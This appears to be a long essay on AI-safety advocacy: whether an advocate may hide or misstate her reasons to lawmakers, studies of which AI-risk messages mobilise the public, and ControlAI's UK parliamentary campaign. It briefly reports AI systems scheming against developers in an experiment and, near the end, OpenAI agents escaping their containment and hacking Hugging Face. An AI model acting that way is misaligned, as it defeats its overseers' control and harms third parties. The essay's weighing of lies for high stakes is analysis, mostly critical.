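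Schwartzman's earlier essay *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) shows why the difference between reasons and motives matters. Schwartzman imagines a judge who thinks either of two legal reasons would justify a ruling but would prefer to rely on one of them. For Schwartzman, a statement is sincere if the speaker means to say it and believes it, while candour also requires some disclosure. According to the abstract, candour is desirable, but judges who give sincere justifications have done what legitimacy demands. By that standard, it seems the judge could base an opinion on only one of the reasons.

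The advocate can apply this test by imagining a proof that AI could never escape human control. If she would still support yearly reports because of biological weapons, she thinks the argument she gave the legislator is sufficient, and she may sincerely offer it alone. If she would lose interest in the bill, she is asking him to accept an argument she thinks fails. She might well pass this test for a cheap reporting requirement and fail it for an international halt.

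Some people would set a stricter standard for motives. *Motive Matters* considers a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. He may find good arguments for his position, but most of us wouldn't call him a reasonable participant in the debate. The essay distinguishes disagreeing because of good reasons from merely being able to offer them. The advocate's hidden motive is much more decent, since she wants to keep people alive. This makes her silence easier to forgive, but it also removes one excuse, because she has nothing shameful to hide.

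Rawls's idea of public reason gives her no reason to stay silent either. He worried about laws that rest only on scripture or another doctrine many citizens reject, whereas the fear of extinction rests on claims about machines, which anyone can dispute. In *Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he allows even religious doctrines into political debate at any time, provided people eventually give adequate political reasons as well. When opponents doubt one another's commitment to shared values, as in disputes over public money for church schools, he thinks it wise for all sides to explain their deeper beliefs.

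### Borrowing the listener's premises

Rawls also allows what he calls "conjecture", which means arguing from beliefs that you think the other person holds, even if you don't hold them yourself. If the legislator is a devout Christian and the advocate is an atheist, the advocate might say, "I'm not religious, but if you believe people answer to God for what they create, you have a reason to want these companies to check what they've built." Rawls insists that conjecture be sincere and not manipulative. The speaker must explain her intentions and say that she doesn't assert the premises herself.

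Schwartzman later defended conjecture against several objections, including that it is insincere and that an outsider lacks the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs. The advocate can answer the charge of insincerity by saying that she is an atheist. She is less able to judge whether her argument is good theology, so she should let the legislator correct her.

Conjecture can't justify the claim about jobs. She could tell him, "I don't think this bill protects jobs, but if you do, you should vote for it." This would be honest but strange, because she could just tell him why he is wrong. Rawls wants people to use conjecture to clear up misunderstandings, and she would be taking advantage of one.

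The tests give different results for the five statements:

| What the advocate does | Is it a lie? | Could she announce the tactic? | Does she think her reasons suffice? | Is she open about borrowed premises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her full view | No | Yes | Yes | She borrows none |
| Talks about weapons and offers to say more | No | Yes | Yes, counting the reason she offers to add | She borrows none |
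| Talks only about weapons and avoids his question | No, but it can mislead | Depends on how she describes it | Only if weapons alone would justify the bill | She borrows none |
| Claims the bill will protect jobs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sends the letter from the parents' group | Not necessarily, but it misleads him about who is writing | No | Perhaps | No, if it argues from beliefs she doesn't share |

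The tests disagree most about the letter. It might contain only true statements and arguments that she considers sufficient, in which case it would meet the requirement of sincere reasons. But that requirement covers only the arguments, and the letter deceives him about who is speaking. He may give it extra weight because he thinks a group of local parents got together and wrote to him unprompted.

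### When the stakes are very high

Some people who accept all this would still accept a lie that lowers the risk of extinction. In an invented example, the false claim about jobs raises the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, and the bill would lower the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. The lie then has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people, which is 8,000 lives on average. Refusing to tell a politician a small lie seems overly scrupulous when so many lives are at stake.

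Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on "dirty hands" argues that a politician may be right to do something and yet be guilty of a serious wrong for doing it. In its best-known example, a politician orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks we should want leaders who will sometimes do such things, but who know that they have done wrong and feel guilty about it. The advocate's situation is closer to his milder example, in which a decent candidate can win only by promising school construction contracts to a crooked ward boss.

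Walzer thought that a wrong remained a wrong even if it had good results, and that the wrongdoer should bear some penalty for it. Leahy and Gabe, who say that people should be honest even if they think honesty increases the chance of doom, similarly insist that anyone who does lie must accept the blame when caught. This would be hard for the advocate, because the legislature might repeal the law if she confessed after the vote, so she would have to go on hiding what she did. She is also much less certain than Walzer's politician about what the wrong would achieve.

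The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick was more comfortable with secrecy. He thought an action could be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. He feared that people's aversion to lying would weaken if everyone knew it was sometimes legitimate. AI safety advocates have already argued about these questions on a public internet forum, so they can no longer keep the discussion private.

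Another reply is that every movement thinks its stakes are exceptional. Opponents of abortion believe it kills millions of children, and some opponents of AI regulation believe that delay will kill patients waiting for cures. If sincere belief in enormous stakes permits lying, the legislator can expect lies from all of them. The stakes may differ, and some movements may be right about theirs, but the reply does show that the person who wants to lie shouldn't be the only judge of whether the exception applies.

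Under Bok's test, the advocate imagines defending her lie to other judges. To convince them, she would have to show that the risk of extinction is real and that the bill would reduce it. If she could do that, she could perhaps have persuaded the legislator without lying. She might object that the judges can study the matter for weeks and he can't. But her own estimates also need checking. If she has a one in ten chance of being caught, and exposure would lower the chances of an equally useful later bill by more than ten percentage points, the lie in the invented example would, on average, lead to more deaths than it prevented.

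The advocate may also have a personal interest in the answer. Leahy and Gabe describe such concealment as lying for personal gain. A commenter objected that people who seek influence to create a better world for everyone aren't acting for personal gain as most people understand it. Another replied that the influence still belongs to the person who lied, and serves that person's idea of what is good. A commenter then suggested that people should be especially confident before doing something normally wrong that also benefits them. An advocate whose white lie gets her invited back to the legislator's office should take that suggestion seriously.

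### What voters can consent to

Leaving out one's main reason affects citizens as well as the legislator, because he votes on their behalf and they will have to obey the law. Schwartzman argues that judges owe the public sincere reasons because society enforces their decisions, and citizens can't evaluate a justification if the real grounds are hidden. The same argument seems to apply to legislation, since voters can't properly consent to a law if they don't know what it is for.

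An advocate might answer that legislators vote for a bill's text and, like Sunstein's judges, don't need to agree on a reason for it. This is a good answer if the bill requires yearly safety reports. A company has to file the same report whether the bill's supporters feared terrorists or superintelligence, and voters who like the requirement get what they expected.

Leaving out one's main reason is hard to defend if the hidden aim changes what the law does. Suppose a bill forbids companies to train a large model until they prove that nobody could use it to design a weapon. An advocate supports the bill because she knows that no company could prove this, so it would work as a ban. Legislators who think they are voting for a safety check would unknowingly be voting for a halt. They might have agreed to a halt if she had argued for one, but she never gave them the chance to decide.

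Hiding the reason for a harmless-looking law can still cause trouble later. If everyone in the debate talked about weapons, and a regulator then has to decide what counts as a "serious risk", companies can plausibly argue that the law does not cover systems escaping human control. The advocate may then get only the protection against weapons that she argued for in public, which is much less than she wanted.

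### Which of the five statements are acceptable

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks it is wrong for the advocate to give her full view, although pragmatists may think it unwise. Talking about weapons and offering to explain her larger worry is nearly as uncontroversial. Leahy and Gabe might still complain if a prominent researcher did this in every speech for years, because they object to people who emphasize their lesser beliefs more than their main ones.

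Nearly everyone rejects the false claim about jobs, except people who would excuse almost anything to prevent extinction. The letter from the parents' group is also very hard to defend. A group may have good reasons to keep its donors' names private, such as protecting them from harassment, but it can say that it doesn't name them instead of pretending that a few worried parents started the group.

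People still disagree about the advocate who talks only about weapons and changes the subject when the legislator asks what else troubles her. It helps to judge her silence separately from her evasion. She may leave extinction out of a short meeting if she thinks weapons alone would justify the bill, the bill does what she says it does, and he isn't depending on her for a complete account of the dangers. Many advocates of candour would still call the omission cowardly. But when he asks, she should either answer or say she would rather not discuss it, because changing the subject stops him from correcting a mistake she helped him make.

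## Which messages move the public

Researchers have tested messages about AI by showing people different arguments and asking what they think, feel or would do. The results seem to favour pragmatists, who want advertisements to open with a concern closer to everyday life than extinction. But this support is less clear than some campaigners have claimed, partly because the studies measure different things.

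### Four things a message can change

Suppose a man hears the advocate explain on the radio that AI could kill everyone. He might come to believe her, start to worry, tell a pollster that he supports a law against superintelligence, or phone his representative.

Believing in a risk, worrying about it, supporting a rule against it and acting on it are separate responses, although people often talk as if each led to the next. A man can believe his heart is in poor shape without worrying about it, and he can worry without going to the doctor. He can also support a rule he never thinks about, as most people support food inspections. Politicians notice phone calls, protests and votes, so action matters most to a campaign that needs public pressure. Action is also the hardest of the four to measure, and researchers often settle for asking people what they would do.

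Social Change Lab is a British organisation that studies protest movements. Its funding proposal on the grant website Manifund pointed out that majorities worry about AI and want stronger regulation, yet few people demonstrate or join a campaign. The organisation calls this the "mobilization gap" and proposed to find out which messages would get more people to act.

### What people say they would act on

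In a March 2026 trial, Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults, about subjects including environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. It assigned the arguments at random and registered its plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, Social Change Lab reports that environmental harm did most to make people willing to act. Jobs came much lower, although people mention them most when unprompted, and extinction came last.

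The technology founder who wants messages to open with nearer harms relies heavily on this trial. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives scores from the trial's index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. The founder doesn't explain how Social Change Lab calculated the index, so readers could easily mistake the 14 for the percentage of people who would act. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that Social Change Lab gave the strongest message 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, the index shows how the messages compare but not how well any of them worked.

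Suppose people rate their willingness to act from 1 to 5, and those who read nothing about AI average 3. If the environmental message raises the average to 4 and the extinction message raises it to 3.14, extinction has 14 percent of the effect and scores 14. But it would also score 14 if the averages were 3.2 and 3.028. Choosing the wrong topic could ruin a campaign in the first case, but in the second none of the messages has much effect, and the campaign should probably focus on something other than its topic.

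The trial measured behavior as well as intentions. More than a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation. But the founder gives only the overall figure, not the figure for each message. If 27 percent of the people who read about the environment signed and 25 percent of those who read about extinction did, the index exaggerates a small difference, but if the figures were 40 and 10 percent, extinction is a poor way to get signatures. Signing a petition at the end of a survey is also much easier than attending a protest. Social Change Lab acknowledged in its proposal that messages might work in an experiment and fail in a real campaign.

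Social Change Lab's ties to the climate movement are a weak reason to doubt its finding that the environmental message did best. Its founder once worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. But it presented the project as a service to AI safety campaigners, who are unlikely to have wanted the extinction message to come last.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used a different method and also found that messages about extinction ranked at the bottom. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each question showed four of the messages at random and asked which would make the respondent most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent answered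 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, while people more often chose those about inequality, mental health and extinction as the weakest.

This method ranks messages well because people can't call everything important. For the same reason, it can't show whether anyone would act. People have to pick a strongest and a weakest message whether they would march about all six themes or none. Each theme's result also depends on only three sentences. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked that theme's messages as best about as often as worst.

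The paper's abstract says that extinction did worst "across all demographics", and the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats this in its summary. But the full paper reports that extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which may matter to a campaign that recruits students.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They therefore have a professional interest in the kind of campaign they recommend. They also take extinction seriously and want laws that would help prevent it, so they have no obvious motive to downplay it.

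The two tests disagree about the best message, partly because they offered people different choices. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include the environment, and the founder notes that Social Change Lab didn't test harm to children from AI companions. The finding that extinction does poorly is more reliable, since it appeared in two countries with two methods. For the advocate, biological weapons would probably be a better opening than extinction. Jobs would probably be better still, but her bill wouldn't protect jobs. Even an organiser who could honestly talk about jobs might be disappointed, because people in the American focus groups cared about their jobs but seldom connected them with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

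### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and, when they can't, hold more firmly to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

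All three barriers have support from research on other subjects, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers operate with AI. Their own results cast doubt on the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although those weapons also kill people. News about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots attracted enormous interest, even though it is a painful reminder of death, especially for parents.

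They also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with affecting public opinion and policy. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many could remember bombed cities from the Second World War. This defends the idea that people need something familiar to relate to, but the film's effect makes the avoidance of death look less important, since the film must have reminded viewers that they might die.

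If unfamiliarity is the main problem, an advocate could keep talking about extinction but explain it better. The founder also suggests that a story needs a victim to save if it is to move people, and that nobody is left to save if everyone dies. The founder attributes this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues, but their third explanation is about personal relevance. An advocate could answer that the eight billion people alive now can still be saved.

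Social Change Lab found that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety. Its founder goes further and says anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Neither claim shows that making people angry makes them act, because people who already go to protests may get angry more easily. To test this, an experimenter would have to give some readers an angry version of a message and others a calm version with the same facts.

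If anger does help, an advocate can be angry and candid at once. The heads of the leading AI companies have said that AI might kill everyone, and they are building it anyway without asking the reader. That gives the reader someone to be angry with, which a description of a future machine does not. Before the trial, Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that the movement needed credible, passionate people who could explain the threats "in human terms". It noted that the news had moved on after Geoffrey Hinton, a famous AI scientist, warned about the end of humanity.

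### Worry

Extinction messages seem better at making people worry. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested stories about existential risk on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who saw them became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about the harm AI does now. Critics of the AI safety movement had often predicted that talk of extinction would distract people from problems such as biased algorithms.

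*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses these experiments, treats them as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. The review also points out that they don't test how institutions divide their time and money. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a government may have time for only one AI bill, and a foundation that pays for research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on discrimination. Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the review also cites, argue that influential plans for governing AI can make its present harms less visible, a claim that an experiment on individual readers can't settle.

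Hoes and Gilardi's result gives some reason to think that viewers of the Future of Life Institute's advertisements about children and work would still care about the children if the advertisements also mentioned the institute's wish to ban superintelligence. It doesn't show whether viewers would keep watching.

A message that frightens people may still be a poor way to mobilise them. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports research by Social Change Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harm was the most likely to make people willing to act.

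The founder also argues that people have become less worried after years of warnings. By the founder's account, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had halved in two years, from 67 to 36 percent. That is hard to reconcile with what Seismic's own researchers write. Trippenbach and colleagues say that this concern is "holding steady", at around 60 percent of people in various polls, and they cite Seismic's survey as an example.

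For that survey, Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single round of interviews can't show a change over two years, so the figure of 67 percent presumably came from another survey, which may have asked a different question. Even a small difference in the question could easily explain the gap. A woman may say yes when asked whether she worries about people losing control of AI, but choose scams, jobs and her children when asked to pick her three biggest worries about AI from a list of ten, though she is exactly as worried as before. The reported fall is therefore poor evidence that warnings have backfired, or that worry has fallen.

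### Belief

The most direct test of a blunt message took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people thought before and after the event.

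The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, but the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

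People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their minds:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The newcomers' responses are encouraging for advocates of candour, since nine of the 15 became more concerned and none became less so. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a very blunt title, and their median estimate was already about 50 percent before the talk. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent.

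The survey also had no comparison group, and one of its authors was the speaker. About 180 people came, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk annoyed them, the results would leave out the people on whom bluntness had backfired. Kestin and Soares mention that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing an argument for it. They didn't ask whether anyone planned to act, or check later whether the change had lasted.

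Even so, the Harvard survey tested an audience that had spent about an hour on the argument, the objections and the answers, which the message experiments couldn't do. If bluntness needs that much time to work, the founder could be right about advertisements while Soares could be right about meetings.

### Support for a rule

Messages may do little to raise support for AI regulation in general, because that support is already high. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a survey of 2,911 British adults, in which 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10 percent had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. People who favoured regulation were also more likely to vote and to be politically active. In a Gallup poll from October 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if these slowed development.

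Many people also agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 percent of American voters agreed with this statement, which comes from the Center for AI Safety. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent agreed. At Soares's talk, 93 percent agreed before he spoke and 96 percent afterwards, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

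These majorities haven't forced politicians to do much, partly because people care more about other problems. When Seismic asked people about important problems without prompting them about AI, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A politician can ignore an opinion that 85 percent of voters hold if hardly any of them would change their vote over it.

The questions are also vague, since "stronger laws" could mean age checks, safety reports or an international halt. The legislator in the advocate's meeting could sincerely tell her that he agrees with the 85 percent and will therefore vote for a bill on deepfakes. To learn whether the public supports the halt she wants, a pollster would have to describe it, and what people would give up for it, before asking.

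### One reading and years of argument

A message experiment usually shows someone a message once and asks questions soon afterwards, while a campaign may repeat its argument for years. A man who first hears about extinction from a stranger on a screen may think it is ridiculous, but feel differently once his newspaper takes it seriously and his level-headed sister brings it up at dinner. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s in which trusted people in a community influenced voters more than the media did. A long campaign can change what those trusted people say, an effect that an experiment doesn't reproduce.

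Participants in an experiment may also have heard its messages before. By March 2026, warnings about extinction had been in the news for three years. If the people most likely to act on the warning had already heard it, the trial measured only the effect of reading it again. A less familiar message, perhaps about how much water a data centre uses, could do better simply because it was new to them, and that advantage might fade as they got used to it.

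Averages can also hide a message's effect on the few people who start a movement. If each participant in the British trial read one argument, only about 300 read the one about extinction. If that argument turned one reader in 500 into a full-time campaigner, the trial would probably have missed the effect, yet the argument would be extremely valuable if millions of people heard it. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, but think such people are unusual. They may well be, but a campaign doesn't need everyone to become an organiser.

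Pragmatists can reply that warnings about extinction have already been tested over the long term and failed. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

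This evidence covers years, which no experiment does, but it can't show what would have happened if scientists and company heads had spent the same three years warning just as prominently about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also caution that search data are volatile and don't reliably predict lasting mobilisation. Someone frightened by a warning about extinction might look up its author, join a group or talk to a friend without searching Google for "AI extinction".

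### Which law people would act for

Even if messages about environmental harm mobilise the most people, those people may not ask for the law the advocate wants. Suppose an environmental message gets 100 people to demand limits on a data centre's water use, and an extinction message gets 14 to demand an international halt. An advocate who wants a halt has 14 supporters from the second message and perhaps none from the first, but one who wants a general AI regulator might recruit from both groups.

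The petition in the British trial asked for AI regulation, which people with almost any complaint about AI could support. An experiment could vary the message and the request separately. Participants would read about either the environment or extinction, and then half of each group would see a petition to limit water use and the other half a petition to halt superintelligence. If the environmental readers signed the superintelligence petition as readily as the extinction readers did, that would be good evidence that concern about nearby harms carries over to larger ones. If they signed only the water petition, advocates of a halt would know that the environmental message was winning support for a different cause.

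Environmental messages may also have an advantage because they are easier to act on, regardless of how much people care. In the Truthout article, Social Change Lab points out that a data centre needs planning permission and a water permit, so residents know which official to contact. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear power plant. People who have just read about extinction usually have no similar local decision to influence, so part of the gap between the two messages might disappear if the extinction message named a bill, a date and a person to call.

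Trippenbach and colleagues, like the founder, hope that campaigns about nearby harms will lead to laws that also help with catastrophic ones. They compare this to how worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into a single cause, "the environment", though they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction. They also warn that such a campaign could stop at parental controls and content warnings, which might calm the public without giving regulators any real power.

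### After the summer of 2026

All of these experiments came before the AI incidents of summer 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

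The clearest sign of a public response is the number of volunteer sign-ups. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. It also describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before. Alarmed by both events, she joined a group called Pull The Plug and helped disrupt a technology industry dinner in London.

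Volunteering takes more commitment than signing a petition, and the biggest jump came in the week when Coxon, an insider, said bluntly that everyone might die. This is some evidence that warnings of extinction can move people to act. But his words may not have caused the jump alone, because PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and people who had already read about the hack may have found him easier to believe. The number is also small for a federation of groups in 17 countries.

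The incidents may have weakened one of the barriers Trippenbach and colleagues describe. In 2025, an AI escaping human control was something from films. After July 2026, advocates could point to a company, a date and a victim, much as child safety campaigners could point to Adam Raine. They could be candid about their main fear and still cite a real event.

Messages about children and messages about extinction may also be less distinct than they were in the experiments. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, read the warnings on her phone just after taking her children to school. Kinder runs an organisation concerned with AI and jobs and knew the policy debate well, but she says she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". Her fear would have fitted both the theme of children, which was strong in the American test, and the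 theme of extinction, which was weak. An advertisement could honestly connect the two, since a parent who fears extinction also fears it for her children.

We can't infer what the wider public thinks from one mother and a few hundred volunteers. None of the surveys described here included the same question before and after the incidents, so we don't know whether there has been a lasting change in public opinion. PauseAI's new members may also leave when news coverage moves on, as it did after Hinton's warning. Social Change Lab could learn a lot by repeating its trial with the same 11 arguments and publishing how many people signed the petition after reading each one.

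## How lawmakers responded to blunt and to modest requests

Since late 2024, ControlAI has told hundreds of politicians, in briefings of about 45 minutes, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Over roughly the same years, supporters of narrower bills in American states asked legislators to require safety reports and impose similar duties. ControlAI has mostly gathered signatures so far, while the narrower bills have become law in three states. The two campaigns asked different people for different things, so these results don't show that modest requests work better.

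### Inside a briefing

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the meetings García Martínez held for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. She wrote to British parliamentarians she had never met, and kept writing when they didn't answer. Most of those who agreed to see her had done little more with AI than ask a chatbot for help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

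She opens with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands the politician the list of people who signed it. If she began by saying that AI could cause extinction, he would ask how, and he has no reason to trust a stranger's answer. He reads the names and sometimes remarks that Bill Gates is there. She admits that she was also surprised to find the heads of AI companies on the list, before explaining what worries them. Developers train these systems instead of programming them line by line, and don't understand how they work inside. In one experiment, AI systems schemed against their developers. She argues that AI should be shown to be safe before it is used, just as engineers have to show that a bridge is safe before anyone drives over it. She also brings polls and newspaper articles to show that voters care. Finally, she asks him to support the campaign publicly.

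Some politicians suspect that company heads who warn about AI are only advertising their products. García Martínez answers that scientists with nothing to sell give the same warnings, and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. She suggests asking people who say this whether boards always work perfectly.

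All this is candid about the danger, but it is also strategic. García Martínez keeps about 80 percent of her pitch fixed and experiments with the rest, trying new arguments on staffers first. The list of signatories also addresses a problem OliviaJ had in Washington, where extinction took too long to explain. A politician who has just read those names will take the subject seriously before hearing the full explanation, and will listen to it.

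By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had supported its strong wording. When it started, people had told it that no lawmaker ever would. ControlAI learned that they were wrong, at least about Britain, by writing to people and asking.

### What the supporters signed

The statement is milder than what is said in the meeting. Politicians who sign it note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They declare that specialised AI is useful but that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

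A lawmaker who signs the statement reports other people's fear of extinction without having to say that he shares it. He also asks for something the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto, which makes signing fairly comfortable for a Labour MP. ControlAI says openly that it wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere, but the statement doesn't mention this. For its first year and a half, the best-known blunt campaign in the field combined a frightening explanation with a rather modest request.

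People can sign such a statement with quite different hopes. In July 2026, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who was leading the campaign there, warned of an "existential risk" when she spoke to Ahmed (2026) for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* But she also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and her idea of success included serious investment in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat. These aims are compatible, since she may want British medical AI and no superintelligence, but an investor in British AI could support the investment without sharing her concern about the risk.

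### Counting the signatures

ControlAI had 112 supporters in February 2026. By 5 May, sixteen months after it began, it had 125. At the end of July, Ahmed said it had "more than 125". The number had almost stopped growing before that summer's incidents, perhaps because ControlAI had turned to legislation.

Critics of these figures point out that only about 35 of the early signatories were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, which decides most of what becomes law. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Critics also say that signing is easy because it commits nobody to vote for anything, and that few signatories have made the issue a priority since.

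In the most favourable assessment, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest in recent political history. They declare a conflict of interest, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also commented on their draft, and they recommend that donors give it more money. However, they publish enough figures for readers to check the conclusion, which depends a good deal on who is counted.

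Of ControlAI's 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. About 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons, recruited at a rate of about 35 a year. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, or about the same rate. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 in about twelve months. By this measure ControlAI did respectably, but not exceptionally. However, it started at a disadvantage, with no contacts in Parliament and about three people to brief politicians. The other two campaigns took up causes that every MP already knew, and the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

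lgonza also reports that about 48.5 percent of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. This says more about persuasion than the total does, because it excludes people who signed without one. But someone who accepts an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI is probably more open to the subject than a colleague who deletes the email. It is also hard to tell conviction from courtesy. García Martínez herself warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, which is why she looks for actions such as an introduction to a colleague.

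The critics are right about the priorities of most signatories, but not all. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, supported the campaign and later argued at length for an international ban. Browne (2026), writing for the defence think tank RUSI, says that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has done more than anyone else to turn the campaign into legislation. A movement may need only a few such people in each parliament, but it can't persuade a government without them.

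### From signatures to bills

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, a peer told the house on 8 January that ministers should recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international prohibition. The same site reports that on 29 January Lord Hunt mentioned ControlAI by name and cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined in. These speeches went well beyond the statement. The peers didn't seem worried that bluntness would make them look ridiculous, although they don't have to win elections.

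Ministers were less forthcoming. On 3 February, Berger asked what the government thought about superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Lord Leong, replied that there was considerable debate and that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030. He added that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was helping to assess the risks.

In March, Sobel proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it and that the government had not endorsed it. It was among the proposals before the Commons during the June debate on the bill.

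This amendment mentions superintelligent AI only once, as a subject for the minister's six-monthly reports (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), so somebody worried only about Russian hackers could vote for it. The emergency power also looks narrower than ControlAI suggested. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the power would help if someone were developing superintelligence on British soil. But a minister could use it only after an AI system had compromised an important network, and only if that system was available to many people or to essential services. A dangerous system that a company kept to itself during training might never meet those conditions. Even blunt campaigners may settle for wording that others will vote for once they start writing amendments.

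In September, Sobel introduced a bolder proposal, a bill written by ControlAI to ban superintelligence in Britain. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make development a crime, punishable by fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The article also notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to take back control, which was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He asked for a complete ban but presented it as a matter of sovereignty, which his listeners already cared about.

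More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister to support the ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. ControlAI had found 93 supporters at Westminster for the mild statement, so support didn't collapse when the request became much stronger. But a letter is nearly as easy to sign as a statement, and by then AI agents had broken into real companies, which may have made lawmakers more willing to sign.

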